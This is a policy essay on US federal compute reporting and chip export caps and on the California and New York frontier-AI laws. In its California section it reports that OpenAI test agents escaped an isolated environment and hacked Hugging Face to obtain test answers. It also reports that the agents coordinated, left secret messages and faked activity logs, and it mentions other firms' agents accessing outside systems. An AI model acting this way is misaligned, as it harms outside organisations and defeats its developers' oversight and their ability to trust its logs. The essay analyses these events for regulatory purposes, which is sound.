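How often companies reported mattered more than the hours it took. If they filed a notice every quarter, each covering the next six months, the bureau would normally hear of a run before it began. With one notice a year and the same six-month horizon, a company could plan a run in the seventh month, finish it in the ninth and release the model before its next notice was due. Annual reports would have been cheaper but would have removed much of the early warning that makes compute disclosure useful.

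Other commenters wanted to change what the rule covered. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) asked for adjusted reporting on open-source models so that the rule would not stifle them. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wanted fuller reports on test results, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips. The law firm Winston & Strawn observed that quarterly reports would give the government advance notice of activities it might want to keep from reaching China. Libertarians fear that gathering information will lead to restriction in this way.

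The bureau had not settled these questions when the administration changed. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished that November in its entry on the *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump rescinded the underlying order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He did so in an order that revoked many of Biden's measures. Industry opposition to the reporting duty was mild, but that did not protect it because the president could end it with a single signature.

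The government presumably still has companies' survey answers from 2024, but they are becoming outdated. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, those of early 2027 would be 64 times the size of those companies described in 2024. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a later president could send out another survey as long as Congress keeps the act in force. An order that Trump signed in 2026 includes some similar tasks, the Congressional Research Service notes, but it relies on voluntary cooperation.

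### Capping chips by country

The bureau published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before Biden left office. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Sales to buyers in 18 partner countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, would generally need no licence if the buyers certified that they would meet certain conditions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, would stay under the existing ban. Nearly all other countries would face a cap, and Fortune (2025) noted that these included close trading partners and allies such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel.

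The bureau measured chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers used for training at the time, scores a little under 16,000. Converted into H100s, the main limits were these:

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
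|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, total for 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The bureau would normally grant licences for a country until its total reached 790 million, and would then refuse them. It could double the allocation of a country whose government gave security assurances. Data-centre companies that passed an intensive review received separate, larger allocations that did not count against the country's total. American cloud companies with worldwide approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could place no more than a quarter outside the partner group, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country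 outside it.

The bureau set the company allocations so that clusters abroad would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models needed. The cap was therefore a form of pacing that applied only to other countries. Companies could still train any model inside the United States, and foreign customers could still use American models over the internet.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the bureau would normally refuse one outside the partner group. It argued that a single theft could give a terrorist organisation permanent access to everything the model can do, and that spreading the technology in stages would give governments time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the next one spread.

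However, models with published weights were exempt. The bureau judged that, for now, their value to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risk, and it knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The judgement may have been right, but it fits poorly with the argument from irreversibility, since nobody can recall published weights either.

Enforcing a cap like this also gives the government information. Each licence application had to include a purchase order so that the bureau could count the chips against the country's total, and buyers of small quantities had to certify how much they had already received that year. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that providers could raise their caps by meeting security standards and accepting strict reporting rules. Companies would therefore have had an incentive to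 disclose more, which the reporting order did not give them.

### Who opposed the cap

Five trade associations, TechNet, CCIA, ITI, SIA and SIIA (2024), wrote to the Biden administration in December 2024 urging it to reconsider its draft rule. They warned against "inadvertently empowering adversaries", much as critics of a one-country pause warn that the work would move elsewhere. Two months earlier, CCIA had offered the bureau its support on reporting. When the rule came out, CCIA (2025) objected that it would significantly affect American firms' ability to install advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote in its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that it was "deeply disappointed".

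Companies used stronger language. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the software and cloud company Oracle, called the draft "wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025). Nvidia protested that the US government had until then wisely refrained from dictating how mainstream computers were designed, marketed and sold. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "sweeping overreach" and said the company looked forward to a return to Trump's policies. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all lobbied against the caps without success, according to a second Fortune article (2025).

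Companies reacted very differently to the cap and the reporting rule, but the kind of rule does not fully explain the difference. Reporting would have taken staff time, while the cap would have reduced sales, and Nvidia earned more abroad than at home. The loudest opponents of the cap sold chips and cloud services, whereas the reporting duty fell mainly on model developers. A cap on training inside the United States would directly restrict developers, and this episode gives little idea of how they would respond.

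### Cancellation, and chip exports since

The bureau had given companies until May 15, 2025, to comply, so that they could study the rule and comment on it. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule. The department argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffery Kessler, who headed the bureau, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. Nvidia welcomed the decision, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

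No company ever had to obey the country caps, so nobody knows whether they would have kept other countries a generation behind. Four months of notice was reasonable for a complicated rule, but it also gave a new administration time to cancel the rule when that was easiest, before any company had reorganised its business around it.

The bureau promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it, but had difficulty doing either. The list of 18 partners was still in the regulations eleven weeks later, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), an online copy of the code. In February 2026 the bureau submitted a final rule for White House review. In its published agenda, it had described a measure to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, followed by a more streamlined framework. It withdrew the submission on March 13, Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws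 AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), so the administration had considered a version of the worldwide licensing it had scrapped. The Commerce Department said that any new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. People who knew the draft told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that it also seemed quite burdensome, and a former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration. In June 2026 the department used its export powers differently, forcing Anthropic to withdraw models it had already released.

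### Why a cap needs a register of chips

A limit on training requires more information than a limit on exports, because customs officials can count chips at a border but cannot see what buyers do with them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building on reporting duties like those in Biden's order. Developers would notify the government before a large training run, and auditors would receive anonymised reports on how data centres use their chips. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with a secret run, though the auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use. Later steps would give each advanced chip an identity number and list it in a registry.

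The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that goes much further. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, and it pairs this cap with registration of chip clusters down to about 16 H100s or the equivalent. Sixteen chips sounds like an absurdly small number to register, but the arithmetic supports it. The time a training run takes is

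operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in use).

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A developer with 100,000 of them in use half the time gets 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. Sixteen chips in constant use provide 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and take about two years to reach 10²⁴. The table also includes a cluster of 1,700 chips, the number one buyer could have imported each year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule.

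| Size of training run | 16 chips, full use | 1,700 chips, half use | 100,000 chips, half use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 7 days | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 years | 2 weeks | 6 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 198 years | 3.7 years | 23 days |

A cap at 10²⁶ is fairly easy to police, because only a very large cluster can break it quickly. At 10²⁴, the 1,700 chips that the bureau thought too few to need a licence would break the cap in two weeks. Inspectors would have to know about clusters some 6,000 times smaller than the ones Biden's order covered. If governments register every cluster of more than 16 chips, someone using a single unregistered cluster would need two years to break the 10²⁴ cap, which gives inspectors a reasonable chance of noticing.

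Ten hidden clusters of 16 chips working together could in theory finish in about ten weeks, although slow links between them would reduce their efficiency. Faster chips would also shorten the time, so the register has to count computing power rather than chips.

A low cap would also require reports from thousands of organisations that have no interest in frontier models, because 16 H100s fit in two standard servers, which a university department or a small company might own. Information-gathering rules impose little burden when they cover 15 technology giants, and Belfield's case for regulating compute depends partly on there being so few frontier developers that a regulator could concentrate on five or ten firms.

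### What a count of training operations misses

In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It claimed only that more compute goes with better performance if the model's design stays the same, and it added that better measures might appear. Critics say the proxy has weakened because developers now use more compute after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers use this compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and, as Ansari describes, for longer computation on each answer.

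Lawmakers can fix part of this by defining training broadly. The bureau's proposed reporting rule counted any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under that definition, a developer that spent 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would have to report, because the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. It would not have to report if only pretraining counted. The Diffusion Rule also counted later training but left out the collection and curation of data, so a developer that used one model to write training material for another might not have had to count that computation.

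Compute spent answering questions is harder to include. The developer does not know the figure when training ends, because it depends on how long customers later let the model work on each one.

The Diffusion Rule partly addressed the problem of a fixed threshold. Its control on model weights exempted any model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used tests, so the threshold would have risen automatically as published models improved. This keeps a rule from becoming outdated, but it ties the threshold to what is already available rather than to what is dangerous. If somebody published a dangerous model, the exemption would expand to cover unpublished models of similar strength.

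Like Heim and Koessler, Belfield would use compute mainly as a trigger for closer review. A developer planning a run above the threshold might have to submit a structured argument that it was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do, and regulators could later decide on release from independent tests. Belfield concedes that the approach would be much less attractive if scaling laws failed, algorithms improved significantly, or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Governments could also base companies' duties on how much they spend on AI research, at any stage of development. Spending is a good basis for reporting duties, but a government could not use it to decide which training run to forbid.

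Compute is still the only one of these measures that an inspector could check before a run begins, so a cap has to rely on it and leave a margin for later improvements to the model. Heim and Koessler cite a five- to twentyfold gain from such improvements. To prevent anything as capable as an unimproved model of 10²⁶ operations, a government would therefore have to set the cap between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The cluster of 1,700 chips would reach the lower figure in about ten weeks.

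## California: from a vetoed safety bill to incident reports and a proposed cap

President Trump could end the federal reporting duty on his own, but no president can repeal a state law. California, where many leading AI developers have their headquarters, passed SB 53 in 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, but in November 2026 his administration recommended powers that go further than that bill did. California is therefore a good test of whether a government that starts by collecting information later uses it to act.

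### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, written in 2024 by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, combined information duties with restrictions. According to the news site Mission Local, developers of frontier models would have had to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and maintain a kill switch. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes the kill switch as the ability to shut a model down promptly. The bill's final text also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without an official approving models in advance, and the attorney general could have sued them if they judged it badly.

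OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. In August 2024, after legislators had addressed some of Anthropic's objections, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported it, as did advocacy groups such as Encode, one of its sponsors. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction".

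The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024. He complained in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", according to the broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Cost and training compute are imperfect guides to danger, but that is a reason to cover more models, and most of the bill's opponents wanted the state to do less. Their stronger point was that nobody in 2024 could yet show a model doing what the bill aimed to prevent, which left Newsom with the evidence dilemma.

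### Trust but verify

Newsom asked three academics to advise him on what to do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill and set out general principles under the motto "trust but verify".

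Officials trust the companies' expertise because the companies know far more about their models than officials do. To verify what the companies say, officials set standards for what companies must publish and give outsiders ways to check it. The group recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models, as well as a system for reporting adverse events, meaning harms that appear once people are using a model.

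The group wanted policymakers to count simulations, modelling, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as past harms, which partly answered the congressional letter. It also argued, from the early history of the internet, that the first choices about a technology and its rules tend to last.

Reports of adverse events would let regulators check whether their existing powers cover the harms that occur, and the legislature could then fill any gap. A limit would follow only where the evidence supported one. The group added that legislators should fit a reporting threshold to its purpose and keep a way to revise it.

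### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

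These large developers must publish a framework explaining whether and how they assess, manage and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must also describe the company's internal governance, its protection of unreleased model weights and its plans for responding to incidents, and the company must review it every year. Before releasing a model, a developer must publish a transparency report on it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for any of this. A company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

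The law's confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that also prepares for earthquakes and wildfires. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Normally every three months, a large developer must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

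CalMatters (2025), a non-profit news service, reported that nobody can obtain incident reports through public records requests. The office shares them with the Legislature and the governor, but may remove parts first. It will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

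Earlier drafts asked for more. In mid-2025 the bill included annual audits by third parties, which legislators had added to carry out the working group's advice. The final law has none. The California State Assembly (2025) listed other late changes in an analysis that September:

- Some categories of incident now counted only if they resulted in actual harm.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
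- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of risk from internal use.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell argues that late amendments also left too few employees protected.

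ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. Officials would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough". The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likes the law because it is narrow. It thinks disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and lets legislators base later rules on risks that have appeared. This is Rinehart's argument for waiting, applied to a state that collects information in the meantime.

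The industry resisted SB 53 less than it had resisted SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, without the doubts it had expressed about SB 1047. Meta, which had opposed the earlier bill, called the new law a positive step after Newsom signed it. OpenAI opposed SB 53 too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, as did the main trade associations. SB 1047 could have kept a model off the market, while SB 53 takes up some of a large developer's staff time and causes it some embarrassment. But legislators had already removed the audits and cut the penalty, so the reaction was milder partly because the information-gathering rule was weaker.

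### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had turned off the safety filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

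State officials discussed the attack at a legislative hearing on August 10. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already explained why the law might not require a report. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the deception was arguable. They thought the attack probably fell outside the test's design, since OpenAI had planned to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not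 to attack a real company. They doubted that it showed a large enough increase in catastrophic risk, because nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited. KQED read the law as excluding this kind of safety test altogether.

The evidence of deception grew stronger after the hearing. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published their findings in late August. Mission Local reports that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. State officials had therefore judged whether the law required a report before they had facts that a good report would have contained. Arnold and Llerena think this is the law's basic mistake, since incident reports should produce such information, not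 depend on somebody already having it.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company. That is reasonable for an ordinary break-in at a company that happens to make AI, but here a developer lost control of its own models, which attacked someone else. The 2025 draft counted some incidents that harmed nobody, so it might well have covered the attack. The office might have learned little even from a mandatory report, because the state laws require not much more than a date and a short summary.

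Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's final text partly supports his claim. It would have required a report within 72 hours if, for example, a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or similar harm, a condition similar to the one that caused the difficulty under SB 53.

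SB 1047's audits might have made more difference. They would have begun in January 2026, and an auditor checking whether OpenAI followed its own safety plan could have looked at the test environment months before the attack. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, makes a similar argument. A kill switch alone would probably have done little in July. According to the California attorney general, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

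### The record after one year

Nobody outside the state government knows how many incident reports California received in 2026, because the first public summaries are due in 2027. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that no frontier company had met the law's threshold for an incident report when the legislature passed the law.

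Several incidents became public even though SB 53 did not cover them, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Reuters connected OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents took over a German website.

KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute's regular assessment of AI companies found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. SB 53 requires each company to follow its published framework but lets the company decide what the framework says. Strong promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives companies some reason to promise less.

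In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53. Ziosi and twelve colleagues treat the law as a response to the evidence dilemma, because it lets the state gather evidence now and use it to write better rules later. They conclude that SB 53 should not be California's last such law. They say the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, has to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and must prepare for recursive self-improvement. The study leaves many decisions to officials, such as how much detail a framework should contain and how to sort incident reports.

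The study's writers know the law well but are not disinterested. Scott Singer, its lead writer, was also a lead writer of the California report that recommended this approach. Cuéllar contributed to both and now works at Anthropic. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. His move may be useful, since Arnold and Llerena doubt that an agency with little authority or expertise can do much with the reports it receives.

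The gap in SB 53 has spread to other states. The law became a model for New York's RAISE Act, which adds registration and a 72-hour deadline, and for Illinois's SB 315. All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, so a company that did not have to report the Hugging Face attack in California would have the same argument in the other two states. California's emergency office cannot fix this by regulation, because the definition is in the statute. Arnold and Llerena would give agencies a narrow power to revise what companies must report as the agencies learn more. The working group had asked for a way to revise thresholds, but SB 53 provides only for advice to the Legislature.

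### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Because the law did not produce a report, officials had to ask OpenAI for one. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were demanding information about the attack. Members of Congress also asked for records and, according to Mission Local, got little. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month.

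OpenAI disclosed to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which summarises the complaint Bonta later filed. But Bonta says the company withheld most of what he wanted. His complaint describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", with some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, as quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

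California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards or oversight. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. As the legal basis for the suit, the complaint's first page lists California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which a state might also use against a polluter, but not SB 53.

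The choice of law affects the penalties. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted the 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, although courts can count violations in other ways. He also wants an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models, which would matter far more to the company than the fine.

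The lawsuit gives some support to Rinehart's claim that existing law already reaches AI, since Bonta did not need a new statute to investigate or sue. But he acted after the damage, and his complaint suggests that even a subpoena did not get him the information he needed. The published frameworks may help his case a little, because he alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. A company's written plan can thus serve as evidence against it even when the state sues under another law.

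### From disclosure to a proposed cap

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a stronger law. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that on August 22 the company said California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". According to Goryachev, a technology blogger, OpenAI asked that companies be required to monitor frontier models during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements at every stage of development. Both requests respond directly to what went wrong in July. They would apply to OpenAI's competitors as well as to OpenAI, but neither would require companies to report more incidents or let officials stop a model.

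On September 18 Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which gave state agencies about two months to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors based inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. It also directed them to speed up work on two new AI auditing laws. SB 813 creates a class of auditors with state credentials, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Moses points out that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

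The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on November 18. It had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state should write baseline standards for all AI companies, order immediate shutdowns in emergencies, and be able to cap recursive self-improvement. The table compares these proposals with the two earlier measures.

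| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (in force, 2026) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own plan and may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Each developer writes and publishes its own plan | The state sets a minimum for all |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
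| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Wider duty |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut a model down | No duty | Verified plans for shutting models down, and state power to order it |
| Recursive self-improvement | No rule | No rule | State power to cap it |

SB 1047 would have required the company to have a kill switch. Under the new proposal, the state could decide when the company must use it. The state could use this power quickly only if officials heard about an emergency quickly, so the shutdown proposal depends on the proposal for wider reporting.

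A cap on recursive self-improvement would be a development limit, and would be harder to apply than a cap on compute. The governor's office describes the danger as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. A company could claim to fall outside that description by having one engineer approve each step. Legislators would have to decide how much of its research a company may automate, and an inspector could not check compliance by counting chips. The recommendations also ask for more transparency about how far companies have automated their research, which the state would need to know before it could set a sensible cap.

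None of these proposals is law. On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the first bill to take up some of them. According to her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the events of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. State-assigned evaluators would work inside the largest developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one. The summary does not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement.

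California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, Moses notes, so a law passed in 2027 would normally begin in January 2028, about eighteen months after the attack. An urgency clause would bring it into force sooner but needs a two-thirds vote. The federal Justice Department also has a task force to challenge state AI laws, including California's.

The recommendations come from Governor Newsom, who leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, does not have to adopt them and could veto a bill, as Newsom did in 2024. OpenAI's request in August favored regulation but did not include a state power to shut down models. Moses expects developers to dislike any such power but thinks well-written safety requirements could win their support.

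Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who signed the 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it either. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the attack.

### Where the evidence came from

Very little of the evidence behind the new proposals seems to have come from SB 53. Hugging Face and OpenAI announced the attack themselves, and researchers could describe it in detail only because OpenAI gave them access. Under OpenAI's terms, the researchers could examine only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Bonta learned about the 80 losses of control from his own investigation. The governor's announcement justified the recommendations by citing dozens of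 recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests, and Bauer-Kahan says people know about such incidents mostly because companies chose to report them.

The state's confidential files might still have influenced the recommendations. The Office of Emergency Services, which helped prepare them, receives the summaries that large developers must send about risks from internal use of their models. One of these summaries could have warned officials about models that attack other computers during testing, but neither the office nor the governor has said that one did, and Snow gave no sign of it when testifying in August.

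SB 53 did help in other ways. It required a named official to explain in public why nobody owed the state a report, which gave legislators a specific fault to fix. It also made one office responsible for receiving reports, and AB 1 would give that office emergency powers. Bauer-Kahan could write her bill as an amendment to an existing law. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years further ahead. That may be so, but SB 53 probably saved some time compared with having no law.

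California's experience fits the theory of waiting better than the theory of reporting. Newsom declined to restrict AI in 2024 because the danger was uncertain, then asked for stronger powers once it became clearer. But the danger became clearer because of an attack on another company, and the state was lucky that the first large incident injured nobody. Under a broader reporting duty, officials could have learned in May that something was wrong, about two months before the attack.

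Companies may also stop volunteering the kind of evidence that California did rely on. OpenAI published an account of the incident, and the state sued it four months later. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that, while reporting stays voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. KQED noted that month that Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers had not disclosed similar incidents but might still have had them.

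## New York: registration, and the industry campaign against state laws

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law in California. Like SB 1047, the bill originally combined reporting duties with a limit on release. Negotiations between Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators removed the limit and added a register of developers and an office that can write new reporting rules. Opposition continued after these changes. A fund backed by technology investors spent millions to defeat the bill's sponsor, and the White House has tried to stop states from enforcing such laws.

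### Three versions of one act

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the first and strictest version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that March. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. They could not release a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that the model committed largely on its own. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year, and they could not punish employees who warned the attorney general of such a danger.

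The amended text that the New York State Senate passed in June did not require audits or protect employees. It also replaced fines based on a developer's computing costs with fixed maximums. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million in the March version to $10 million in the June version. The amended text kept the ban on release, and the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply.

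Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to replace it. In her memorandum, quoted in the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her complaint is partly justified. The bill never defined an unreasonable risk, so a developer could not be sure before a release whether it was breaking the law. Courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness in accident cases, but there they have many earlier accidents to compare.

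Legislators introduced the replacement on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to another law firm's summary, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the old one and replaced it with mostly Californian wording.

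| | March 2025 draft | Passed June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for employees who give warnings | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, narrower definition |
| Court orders against a developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Registration and fees | No | No | Yes |
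| Agency power to add reporting duties | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of computing costs | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of computing costs | $30 million | $3 million |
| Who counts as a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |

*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the main changes as the revenue test, the lower fines and a delay until January 2027. Removing the release ban and court orders seems more important, because no other part of the bill could have kept a model off the market. The attorney general may still be able to seek an order under other New York laws, as Bonta is doing in California.

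Because of the revenue test, a start-up that spent $2 billion on training and sold nothing is not a large developer under the final act, though it would have been under the June 2025 version. It must still report incidents, but the final act provides fines only for large developers that fail to do so.

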